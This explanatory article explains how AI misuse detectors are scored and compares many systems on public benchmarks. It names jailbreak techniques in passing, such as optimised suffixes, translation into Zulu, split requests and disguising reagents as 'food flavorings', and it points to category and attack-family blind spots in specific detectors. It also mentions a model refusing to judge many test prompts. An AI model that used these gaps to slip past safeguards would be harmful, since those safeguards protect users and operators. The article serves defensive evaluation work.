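# What aggregate scores hide when misuse detectors are evaluated for deployment

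## What a misuse detector does and how it is scored

A misuse detector is software that flags harmful requests to an AI model, harmful answers from the model, or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Some detectors are classifiers, usually small models trained for this one task. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. AI companies run detectors around chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, firms that build products on the underlying models often add their own, and online platforms screen their users' posts in a similar way. Detectors are needed to catch misuse that a language model's own safety training fails to prevent. For example, a user can sometimes write a *jailbreak*, an input that makes the model give help it would otherwise refuse. Research papers also call detectors guardrails, guard models, moderation filters or supervision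 systems.

Developers mostly describe a detector by an *aggregate score*, a single number such as accuracy, F1 or AUROC that averages its performance over types of harm, kinds of attack, thresholds or users. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the detector needs more specific facts, such as which harmful requests it will miss and how many ordinary users it will block by mistake. How much of this a reader can infer from an aggregate score depends on how the detector works and what the score averages.

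### Where detectors sit and what follows a flag

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, sort detectors by when they act: before the model receives the prompt, while it computes, or after it has answered. An input detector reads the prompt and can stop it before the model processes it. The input may include more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on Claude Fable 5 extend to files, web search results and the model's stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. An output detector reads the answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent.

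Detectors that read prompts and answers separately can miss misuse that shows only when the two are read together. During tests of Anthropic's earlier detectors, attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and nothing in the answer alone revealed the substitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the remedy, an *exchange classifier* that reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that this classifier first assesses the prompt and then checks the answer in small batches of tokens (words or parts of words) while the model is still writing. Other detectors work inside the model, such as a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The model has to compute these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.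 Some detectors judge a whole conversation, since a plan for violence may only become visible over many messages.

On a platform that hosts user content, the detector reads posts, images or shared links. Even when there is no AI model to guard, it still sorts items into those to leave alone and those to act on.

A flag has no effect until the operator attaches an action to it. The simplest action is refusal, which replaces the model's answer with a fixed text such as an apology. A flag can also send the exchange to a second, more accurate detector for a final judgement, in which case the user notices nothing unless the second detector agrees. Claude Fable 5 uses a *fallback*, in which a less capable Claude model answers the flagged request and the user sees a notice that the model has changed. If the user has switched this off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can resume it by editing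 the message or choosing another model.

Other actions target the person or the account, and they usually involve human reviewers. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged conversation in context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says they may then dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation, or ban the account. Banned users can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. For hosted content, OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, its page on transparency and moderation, also lists removing forum posts and limiting sharing. A mistaken flag may therefore delay a user by a few seconds or lead to the loss of their account.

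### From a score to a decision

Most flags are based on a numeric score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the company's free moderation model returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each type of harm. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Moderation*, recommends starting from the overall flag and using the category scores for logging, routing and human review queues. Detectors that answer in words need an extra step to produce a score. Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, writes "safe" or "unsafe" as the first token of its answer, and *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local language use, takes the probability of that token as the score.

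The operator turns the score into a decision by choosing a *threshold*. Under the usual rule, which Sameni (2025) gives in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, an item counts as positive (here, harmful) if its score is at or above the threshold τ, and as negative otherwise. Sameni points out that τ is the only thing left to choose for a trained detector and a given test set. Choosing it determines all the counts of right and wrong decisions. The threshold and the two resulting error rates make up the detector's *operating point*.

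Many papers set the threshold τ to 0.5 by convention. Security researchers tend to start from a limit on false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) run the detector on a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only a share α of them scores higher. With 1,000 harmless prompts and an α of 1%, the threshold lies just below the tenth-highest score. Cunningham and colleagues similarly set their exchange classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real users' chats. An operator can also start with a set of known attacks and lower the threshold until the detector flags nearly all of them.

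### The metrics on one test set

Every metric needs a test set in which someone has labelled each item harmful or harmless. The criteria for those labels can differ, so two papers can report "recall" and mean different things by it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 detectors, tests for harmful intent, so it labels a harmless question wrapped in the text of a known jailbreak as harmless. Tehabsim and colleagues instead measure the detection of attack prompts, and they warn against reading their rates as rates of harmful outputs prevented.

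In this invented example, a detector with its threshold at 0.5 screens 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts fall into three *harm categories*, the types of harm that the detector's policy covers.

| Test prompts | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Self-harm | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Biological weapons | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All harmful | 500 | 440 (true positives, TP) | 60 (false negatives, FN) |
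| Harmless | 500 | 20 (false positives, FP) | 480 (true negatives, TN) |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 540 |

The four counts TP, FN, FP and TN are enough to compute five of the common metrics.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 440 / 500 = 88.0% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 20 / 500 = 4.0% |
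| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 440 / 460 = 95.7% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 920 / 1,000 = 92.0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.917 |

Recall is also called the detection rate or true-positive rate. Wang and colleagues report one minus recall on jailbreaks, the share of attacks that get past the detector, as the "pass guardrail rate". Recall is computed only from the harmful rows and the false-positive rate only from the harmless row, so neither changes if the tester adds more prompts of the other kind. Precision is computed from both, so it also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all traffic that is harmful, which is 50% in this test set and usually far lower in real use.

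Accuracy is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that the detector classifies correctly. In the example, the detector flags 88% of harmful prompts and lets 96% of harmless ones pass. Because there are equal numbers of each, accuracy is the average of the two rates, 92%. If the numbers were unequal, the larger group's rate would count for more.

F1 can also be computed as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 880 / 960, so the 480 harmless prompts that the detector correctly let pass do not affect it. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two, and a detector cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one. *Evaluation Metrics* (Bhaskhar, 2022), a set of lecture slides for Stanford's machine-learning course, gives the example of a classifier whose threshold is so high that it flags only one item out of twenty, correctly. Its precision is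 1 and its recall is 0.1. Their ordinary mean would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

All five results apply to only one threshold. Suppose the operator raises it to 0.8 without changing the detector itself, which then flags 400 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones. Recall falls to 80% and the false-positive rate to 1%. Precision rises to 98.8%, while accuracy falls to 89.5% and F1 to 0.884.

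AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the threshold from the picture. To draw the curve, one moves the threshold through all its possible values and plots recall against the false-positive rate at each. The example has already supplied two points: a recall of 88% at a false-positive rate of 4%, and 80% at 1%. The area under the complete curve is recall averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1:

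AUROC = ∫ recall(u) du, for false-positive rates u from 0 to 1

Sameni shows that this area, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful item above every harmless item gets 1. AUROC can't be calculated from the table of counts above, because the table records only which side of one threshold each prompt fell on, not its score. Some researchers prefer AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. It also averages over thresholds but, like precision, it varies with the share of harmful items in the test set.

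### Averaging over harm categories

The recall of 88% in the example is a *micro-average*, the share of all 500 harmful prompts that the detector flagged. A *macro-average* is the unweighted mean of the recall in each category. The detector flagged 95% of the prompts on cyber offence, 90% on self-harm and 40% on biological weapons.

Micro-averaged recall = (285 + 135 + 20) / (300 + 150 + 50) = 88%

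Macro-averaged recall = (95% + 90% + 40%) / 3 = 75%

Both figures are correct, and the 13-point gap between them comes entirely from the weights. The micro-average counts each prompt equally, so cyber offence, with 300 prompts, has six times the weight of biological weapons, with 50. The macro-average gives each category a third of the weight, whatever its size. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification*, a textbook chapter, shows the same effect for two classes with precisions of 0.5 and 0.9. The macro-average is 0.70, but the micro-average is 0.83 because the classifier made many more positive calls for the class with higher precision. The chapter recommends that readers who care about small classes compute the macro-average.

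The two averages of recall are equal when all categories are the same size, as in the input test by Waibl and colleagues, which has exactly 100 harmful prompts per category. Precision and F1 are harder to split by category than recall, because a false alarm has no category unless the detector assigns one. OpenAI's moderation model does this, but many simpler detectors do not.

### The deployer's decision and the use of a single score

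A deployer, the company that runs the model or the product, has to decide whether to switch on a given detector, with a given threshold and action, for given traffic. These choices depend on one another. Cunningham and colleagues screen all conversations with a classifier that uses little compute and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. They can set the first threshold that low only because a flag at that stage leads to a second look. If it led to a refusal, about one exchange in ten would be refused. Google's guidance for developers also ties the choice of metric and threshold to the costs, benefits and risks of the particular problem.

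Speed and price also matter. Waibl and colleagues compare a detector that catches 95% of harmful items, costs a dollar per call and takes three seconds with one that catches 90%, costs a tenth of a cent and takes a tenth of a second. The two would rank close together on an accuracy leaderboard, but few products could use them interchangeably. Traffic also differs between products. A homework helper and a tool for security engineers receive very different requests, and the surest way to learn how a detector behaves on either product's traffic is to run it there. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" for doing this, in which the detector records its flags on a customer's live traffic but blocks nothing, so the customer can adjust the settings before turning on blocking.

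No single number settles a decision of this kind, but developers have mostly sound reasons for publishing one, the most obvious being that it makes detectors easier to compare. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares a detector with 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to rivals with 7 to 27 billion. It reports macro-averaged F1 on every benchmark, following the protocol established by an earlier detector, WildGuard, so readers can compare old and new results without rerunning anything. AUROC has a further advantage for comparisons because it does not depend on the choice of threshold or on the proportion of harmful items in the test set.

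Often the developer also does not know where the detector will be used. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard model called LLaDA-Guard, reports AUPRC and F1 at a threshold of 0.5, on the grounds that tuning the threshold properly would require knowing the real ratio of harmful to harmless items, which is often unknown. That seems fair for a model that others will download and use for their own purposes, but it leaves the tuning to whoever deploys the model.

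A single score speeds up development. A team that tries dozens of variants needs a rule for choosing one, and *Single number evaluation metric*, a handout from a deep-learning course, recommends agreeing on one metric for this purpose. In a small-scale example, *Reflex-Guard* (2026) ranks seven candidate classifiers by F1, with the top two scoring 0.955 and 0.954, and takes the winner on to harder tests after also checking recall and AUROC. A gap of 0.001 is little evidence that one of the top two is better, but the team had to continue with one of them, and either would have been good enough.

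Single scores are also useful once the detector is in service. In a *regression test*, engineers run the same items through a system before and after a change to see whether anything has become worse. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) does this for probes that stay fixed while developers update the underlying model. It tracks the change in AUROC and the ratio of the false-positive rate after the update to the rate before. It counts a probe as damaged if that ratio is 2 or more, or 0.5 or less. A check like this can run automatically after every update, which would be hard if an engineer had to read a full breakdown by category each time.

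## A test of 33 moderation systems: how detection varies by type of harm

Developers publish most of the scores for misuse detectors and usually choose the test sets themselves. BELLS-O, an independent test by Waibl and colleagues, covers 33 systems from 17 developers and gives results for each type of harm as well as totals. A system's overall detection rate often differs from its rate for a particular type of harm. OpenAI's free moderation model, omni-moderation, detects 74.1% of the harmful requests in the test but only 38.0% of those about manipulation, such as scams and phishing. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI chatbot model prompted to act as a detector, detects 89.5% overall but 66.6% of the requests about self-harm.

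### What the benchmark contains

None of the researchers works for a company that sells detectors, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work with a grant. The researchers tested specialised detectors, such as Llama Guard 4 and the commercial product Lakera Guard, alongside general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each general-purpose model received the same short instruction to output 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one.

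The main test set has 1,400 prompts, with 100 harmful ones in each of 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. For most categories, the authors wrote 30 of the harmful prompts, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two authors approved every prompt. The set excludes borderline cases, so a detector that does badly here is failing on requests that most people would find easy to judge. A second set pairs the same prompts with answers to test output detectors. It omits hate speech because a model's reply to a hateful statement tends to agree with it without adding anything harmful. The authors ran 24 systems on the first set and 23 on the second, nearly all five times.

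Jailbreaks have separate test sets. The researchers wrapped 720 of their prompts, 100 of them harmless, in 13 attack techniques, producing 6,406 test prompts. They added 9,069 more from a tool that combines attack components automatically, as well as two public collections. Two other public collections cover *prompt injection*, in which someone tries to make an AI model follow instructions planted in text it will read, such as a web page. The researchers ran each of 19 systems once on these tests. They also measured how long most systems take to process a single request and what 1,000 requests cost.

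### Results by type of harm

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a specialised detector from the Chinese developer Qwen, performs best on harmful requests, with a recall of 94.9% and no false alarms on the 300 harmless prompts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b follows with 93.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant. An earlier benchmark by the same group, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), instead found that simply asking a leading general-purpose model whether a question was harmful worked better than the specialised products.

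The table gives the recall of four systems in each category, with the average for all 24. The Microsoft product's results come from a single run.

| Type of harm | Average of 24 systems | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | GPT-5.2 | omni-moderation | Microsoft Analyze Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality (cheating, plagiarism, spam) | 65.7% | 88.0% | 82.4% | 47.2% | 21.0% |
| Hate speech | 73.3% | 85.0% | 64.4% | 76.0% | 90.0% |
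| Harmful manipulation | 74.4% | 93.0% | 94.8% | 38.0% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 76.1% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 46.2% | 13.0% |
| Self-harm | 77.6% | 91.0% | 66.6% | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| Cyber offence | 85.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 100.0% | 93.0% | 68.0% | 93.0% |
| Illegal activities | 86.9% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 29.0% |
| Physical harm | 90.1% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 74.0% |
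| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 90.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 88.0% | 51.0% |
| Harm to minors | 90.6% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| All harmful requests | 81.6% | 94.9% | 89.5% | 74.1% | 52.9% |

Some categories are hard for nearly every system. Even Qwen3Guard misses 12% of the requests about cheating and spam and 15% of the hate speech. Other weaknesses are specific to individual systems. The authors call a category a *blind spot* when a system's recall in it is at least 20 points below that system's overall recall, and they list 30 blind spots across the two test sets. Of these, 12 concern integrity and quality, and 7 concern harmful manipulation. Four products (omni-moderation, Llama Guard 4, Microsoft's Analyze Text and an Nvidia detector) account for 19 of the 30.

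The rule misses some of the worst results because it compares a system's recall in each category only with that system's overall recall. Google's ShieldGemma-2B detects none of the requests about cyber offences and none about privacy. Its overall recall is 18.3%, so no category can be 20 points lower, and the system does not appear on the list. Deployers would do better to look for categories where recall is below the minimum their product needs.

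Overall recall can mislead in two other ways. Qwen3Guard has a label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", and its 94.9% recall counts that label as a flag. If the operator lets controversial requests through, recall falls to 82.3%. The smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no usable verdict on 19.7% of the prompts, mostly because it refused to engage with them. Its 61.9% recall covers only the prompts it judged.

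### How the mix of requests sets the total

The overall recall in BELLS-O is a micro-average, which makes it a weighted sum of the category recalls. If n_c of the N harmful prompts belong to category c, and the detector's recall in that category is r_c, then:

Overall recall = Σ (n_c × r_c) / N = Σ w_c × r_c, where w_c = n_c / N

Overall recall combines the detector's recalls r_c with weights w_c set by whoever assembled the test set. In BELLS-O every weight is 1/11. Equal weights are sensible for a general benchmark, but no real product receives as many requests about nuclear weapons as about plagiarism. With other weights, omni-moderation's overall recall could be anywhere from 38.0%, its lowest category recall, to 95.0%, its highest.

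Omni-moderation and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost identical overall recall, 74.1% and 74.0%, but omni-moderation detects 87.4% of the requests about self-harm and Sonnet only 52.6%. Such a difference can matter a lot when choosing a detector. The table below applies their recalls in three categories to two invented products, a wellbeing app and a homework helper, and assumes that all harmful requests to either product fall into these categories.

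| Type of harm | omni-moderation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Share of harmful requests, wellbeing app | Share of harmful requests, homework helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 52.6% | 70% | 10% |
| Sexual content | 68.0% | 82.0% | 20% | 20% |
| Integrity and quality | 47.2% | 59.2% | 10% | 70% |

For the wellbeing app, the totals are:

omni-moderation: 0.7 × 87.4 + 0.2 × 68.0 + 0.1 × 47.2 = 79.5%

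Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.7 × 52.6 + 0.2 × 82.0 + 0.1 × 59.2 = 59.1%

For the homework helper, they are:

omni-moderation: 0.1 × 87.4 + 0.2 × 68.0 + 0.7 × 47.2 = 55.4%

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.1 × 52.6 + 0.2 × 82.0 + 0.7 × 59.2 = 63.1%

Omni-moderation and Sonnet have nearly equal totals, but out of 1,000 harmful requests to the wellbeing app, omni-moderation would miss about 205 and Sonnet about 409. On the homework helper, Sonnet would do better, missing roughly 77 fewer requests per 1,000.

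Changing the mix of categories can reverse the ranking of two detectors only if each is better in at least one category. Qwen3Guard has higher recall than omni-moderation in all 11, so it would rank higher under any mix of them. The overall score therefore ranks these two correctly, but a reader needs the breakdown by category to confirm that.

The calculation assumes that a detector's recall within a category is the same for every product, which may not hold. Harmful manipulation includes phishing, misinformation and psychological abuse, so recall in that category depends on the mix of these requests. Recall also depends on how prompts are worded. Omni-moderation catches 62.0% of the hand-written prompts and 76.8% of those from existing datasets. Almost all the prompts are in English, and detection can differ between languages.

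Sonnet's figures also depend on the instruction it received. In a separate trial of three instructions, its accuracy was 74.5% with the short one and 84.5% with either of the two longer ones, while GPT-5.2 did best with the short one. The authors gave all the general-purpose models the short instruction to stay neutral, and they say this understates what Sonnet can do. A company planning to use Sonnet as a detector would presumably try several instructions first, and would have to measure the category recalls again for the one it chose.

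### Whether the gaps are real

Recall estimated from 100 prompts per category is imprecise. If the true recall is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 9 points on either side of the estimate. Each system's accuracy barely changed over the five runs, but that doesn't narrow the interval. Every run used the same prompts, and the uncertainty is about how the system would handle different ones.

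BELLS-O has so many category results that some will look bad by chance. There are 494 in total, from 24 systems and 11 categories on the input side and 23 systems and 10 categories on the output side. If every system had a true recall of 75% in every category, the gap between a system's recall in one category and its overall recall would have a standard error of about 4 points. About two of the 264 input-side results would still fall 10 or more points below the system's overall recall. A gap of 20 points would be nearly five standard errors, so chance would almost never produce one.

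Noise therefore cannot explain the whole list of blind spots, but it does affect which systems are on it. The detector ThinkGuard is listed for a gap of exactly 20.0 points on output, and Llama Guard 4 for one of 20.4 points on manipulation. With another 100 prompts, either might drop off, and systems with gaps of 17 or 18 points might join. Waibl and colleagues also warn about gaps close to the threshold. Omni-moderation's gap of 36 points on manipulation is far too large for noise to take it off the list. Sonnet's and omni-moderation's intervals for self-harm, 43–62% and 79–92%, are also far apart.

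The second test set offers a partial check because it contains answers to the same requests. Omni-moderation does no better there, with a recall of 32.0% on manipulation. But for self-harm, GPT-5.2's recall rises from 66.6% on requests to 95.2% on answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rises from 38.2% to 89.0%. One plausible reason is that a question about suicide can look like a plea for help, whereas an answer with instructions is plainly dangerous. GPT-5.2's low figure on requests is therefore much less worrying for a company that also screens answers.

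#### Categories outside the product's policy

A detector may also miss a type of harm because its developer never set out to detect it. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, the documentation for Analyze Text, lists four categories: hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A later Microsoft page lists the same four. In BELLS-O, Microsoft's detector catches 74% to 93% of the requests in the corresponding categories, with an average of 86.8%. It catches 7% of the requests about cyber offences and 13% of those about privacy, which are not on the list. Its overall recall of 52.9% mostly reflects how many of the benchmark's 11 categories Microsoft chose to cover.

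Omni-moderation is less clear-cut. OpenAI publishes its own score for each of the model's 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and "illicit" content. None specifically covers manipulation, privacy or academic dishonesty, the model's three worst categories in BELLS-O. But some scams would probably count as illicit, so the policy may explain only part of the 38.0%.

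If a detector is weak on a category its policy covers, a lower threshold or further training may help, but if the policy leaves the category out, the deployer needs a second detector. Requests get through in both cases, so it seems right to count them as misses when assessing a particular product's safety. It would be less fair to treat misses in categories the policy leaves out as evidence that Microsoft built a poor classifier.

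General-purpose models used as detectors have no such fixed list of categories. GPT-5.2 had to use its own definition of "harmful", so its misses on hate speech and self-harm may reflect a narrower definition than the test's. Its overall accuracy fell from 93.9% with the short instruction to 89.8% with the test's list of categories, but that trial did not report results by category.

#### When the test set resembles the detector

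In the first run, Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored highest by a wide margin, at about 97%. The researchers found this suspicious because a modified Mistral model had generated the synthetic prompts. Language models leave statistical regularities in their text, and a related model may pick them up. Only harmful prompts were synthetic, so a detector that reacted to Mistral's style would have gained recall without raising any false alarms.

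A model from outside the test then rewrote the 380 synthetic prompts. Ministral's score fell 3 points to about 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. Over 1,100 harmful prompts, that drop is roughly 33 prompts, or 9% of those rewritten. This is good evidence of a real effect, since wording that was harder in general would have lowered other systems' scores too.

It is less certain that the rewriting removed the whole effect. In the final input set, the Mistral models detect a slightly higher share of the synthetic prompts than of the others, but so do most systems. A Mistral model generated every answer in the output set before the rewriting, so there are no human-written answers to compare with. Ministral 3B has the highest recall on that set, 96.1%, and flags 6.9% of the harmless answers, more than any other system except Lakera Guard. Both figures would be expected if it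 still reacted to the style. However, Mistral Large 3, from the same company, raised no false alarms, so there may be another explanation.

Prompt selection could have introduced a similar bias. Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the synthetic prompts that went forward for human approval, was also one of the systems tested. It detects 77.4% of the synthetic prompts and 57.8% of the rest. This is the largest difference of any system, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the second largest. The paper does not rule out that the filter favoured prompts that Claude models detect more easily.

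### A second benchmark with different domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 detectors in *GUARDSET-X*, using a much larger and differently organised dataset. They collected more than 150 real policies, including platform rules, company codes of conduct and laws, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules from them. For each rule, language models then wrote examples that break it and harmless examples on the same subject, producing over 100,000 examples in eight domains. One of the lead authors works at Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the research.

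Their main metric is F1, so the scores are not directly comparable with the recalls in BELLS-O, but they vary at least as much. The table shows the scores of three of the detectors in selected domains.

| Domain | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, messaging | 0.497 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.850 |
| Finance | 0.646 | 0.585 | 0.904 |
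| Law | 0.622 | 0.566 | 0.802 |
| Education | 0.447 | 0.335 | 0.800 |
| Code generation | 0.510 | 0.390 | 0.638 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 0.644 | 0.060 | 0.782 |

IBM's Granite Guardian does best in finance, and Kang and colleagues suggest that its training may have focused on regulated business content. On cybersecurity, the three detectors score within 0.05 of each other, so a test limited to that domain would give little reason to prefer one over another.

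Kang and colleagues also tested four versions of Meta's Llama Guard on 23 risk categories from the rules of Instagram, which Meta owns. Average F1 rose from 0.294 to 0.605. It rose most in categories that early versions had barely covered, such as misinformation, where it went from 0.045 to 0.692. But on hate speech, F1 fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. They conclude that newer versions cover more risks without reliably improving on the common ones.

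The fall on hate speech is small and would be weak evidence on its own, but the results by domain are stronger evidence. Llama Guard 4 beats Llama Guard 2 on social media but does worse in every other domain, and on data protection it finds almost nothing. The improvement on Instagram's rules is therefore a poor guide to performance in other uses, and a company that upgraded because of the better average could have ended up with a worse detector for its purposes.

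Results for the same category can also differ between the two benchmarks. Hate speech is one of Llama Guard 4's better categories on Instagram's rules, with an F1 well above its average. In BELLS-O, its recall on hate speech is only 42.2%, compared with 70.4% overall. The benchmarks use different metrics and different examples, and most of the hate speech in BELLS-O consists of plain statements that do not ask the model for anything. Deployers evidently need to know more than a category's name to judge what the detector will catch.

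A detector's results may also change without a new version. Waibl and colleagues compared their figures with a run from about six months earlier. GPT-5.2's recall on harmful requests had fallen by 4.3 points, although they had specified the same model version, and they could not identify the cause. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 20.3% over the same period, most likely because the vendor updated it.

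### Why BELLS-O has no overall score

Some benchmarks go further than averaging over categories. CircleGuardBench, from the AI safety company White Circle, combines accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks into one number. Waibl and colleagues report recall, false-positive rate, delay and cost separately because the right balance between them depends on the deployment. Their leaderboard shows the *Pareto frontier*, the systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on another.

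A benchmark that included cost in its score would have to assume the same level of traffic for all its readers, and the test's cost figures show how much that assumption matters. Running Qwen3Guard on a rented processor costs about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it handles them one at a time, and 0.4 cents in large batches. Using gpt-oss-120b through a commercial provider costs 6.4 cents. gpt-oss-120b would therefore be cheaper for a product with little traffic, while Qwen3Guard would be much cheaper for a product with heavy traffic.

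The jailbreak results show most clearly why recall and false-positive rates should be reported separately. Lakera Guard detects 95.3% of the attacks but also flags 81.9% of harmless requests written in a similar form. GPT-5.2 detects 90.5% and flags 15.9%. Lakera Guard ranks first on recall alone, although it barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when both are written as jailbreaks. Comparing the two systems' recall at the same false-positive rate would be fairer.

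The 81.9% false-positive rate is the plain average of the rates on three test sets, which were 53.6%, 95.9% and 96.2%. The 95.9% is weak evidence because all the harmless prompts in that set wrap the same sentence. If every harmless prompt counted equally, the average would be about 76%. Lakera Guard is also meant to recognise attacks whatever they ask for, so its developer could reasonably call many of these flags correct. Few ordinary users write prompts in this form. On the 300 everyday prompts in the main test, Lakera Guard flagged 20.3%, which is much lower but still too many for most products.

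On prompt injection, the dedicated detectors do much better. Lakera Guard detects 95.6% of the injections with a false-positive rate of 14.4%. PIGuard, an open detector built for this purpose, detects 92.1% and flags only 0.3% of the harmless texts, although it did poorly on jailbreaks, with a detection rate of 72.7% and a false-positive rate of 58.5%. No general-purpose model detects more than 69.2% of the injections. Some of that gap arises because these models were told to judge whether a text was harmful, and many injected commands are harmless in themselves.

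## Jailbreak detectors that rank well and still miss whole attack families

Overall recall can hide a kind of jailbreak that the detector never catches, just as it can hide a weak harm category. An attacker who finds this gap can use it every time. In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on twelve *attack families*, groups of jailbreaks built in the same general way. Four of the detectors read a model's internal signals, and each was run on four models. In 11 of these 16 combinations, the detector caught fewer than a fifth of the prompts in at least one family, even though its AUROC for that family was at least 0.85.

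### The detectors and the attacks

MTK, the detector they studied most closely, comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It uses 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, MTK finds the harmless references closest to the new prompt and counts how many malicious ones are even closer. An algorithm trained only on harmless prompts then scores how unusual the sequence of counts is. The idea is that a harmless prompt stays near harmless references at every layer, while a jailbreak starts near malicious ones and moves away.

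Zhang and colleagues reported a recall of 95% at a false-positive rate of 5% on one model, Llama-2. Their main comparison covers four models and ten attacks but gives only AUROC. The MTK detector has an average AUROC of 0.940 and beats seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 model-attack combinations.

The other three internal detectors are simpler. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (the changes that training on it would make to the model) with those of known unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it refuses. The third is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts. As a baseline, Tehabsim and colleagues added windowed perplexity, which reads only the text and flags prompts that contain improbable strings of characters.

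The attacks are all published. Their methods include adding an optimised suffix to the request, translating it into Zulu, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, wrapping it in persuasion, and having a second language model rewrite it until it works. Most families have 500 prompts, but five have between 19 and 80. For the main results, the researchers set each threshold on about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, and measured false alarms on 500 others.

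### Why AUROC can be high when recall is near zero

SAA, one of the suffix attacks, shows the problem most clearly. On Llama-3, MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, but with the threshold set for 5% false positives, it detects only one SAA prompt in 500 (a recall of 0.002).

Both figures are correct. An AUROC of 0.918 means that an SAA prompt outscores 91.8% of harmless prompts on average. At a threshold set for 5% false positives, a prompt has to outscore 95% of them to be flagged. SAA scores are bunched just below that threshold, so few of the prompts clear it. If the scores were more widely spread, many would.

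The curve from which AUROC comes leads to the same conclusion. Suppose recall is r at a false-positive rate of u. Recall can only rise as the threshold falls, so it is at most r for all false-positive rates below u, and at most 1 above it:

AUROC ≤ u × r + (1 − u)

A detector that catches no attacks at a 5% false alarm rate can still have an AUROC as high as 0.95. If the operator tolerates only a 1% false alarm rate, a detector that catches nothing can have an AUROC as high as 0.99.

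Most readers probably expect something better from 0.918 because they picture two bell curves. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts both followed normal distributions with the same spread, recall would be:

Recall at u = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − u))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.918 would give a recall of about 63% at 5% false positives and 36% at 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and concluded that recall for several attack families is well below what their AUROC would suggest.

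The table shows MTK's AUROC and recall for five of the families, with thresholds set for 5% false positives on real users' prompts.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (optimised suffix) | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100.0% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu (translation) | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
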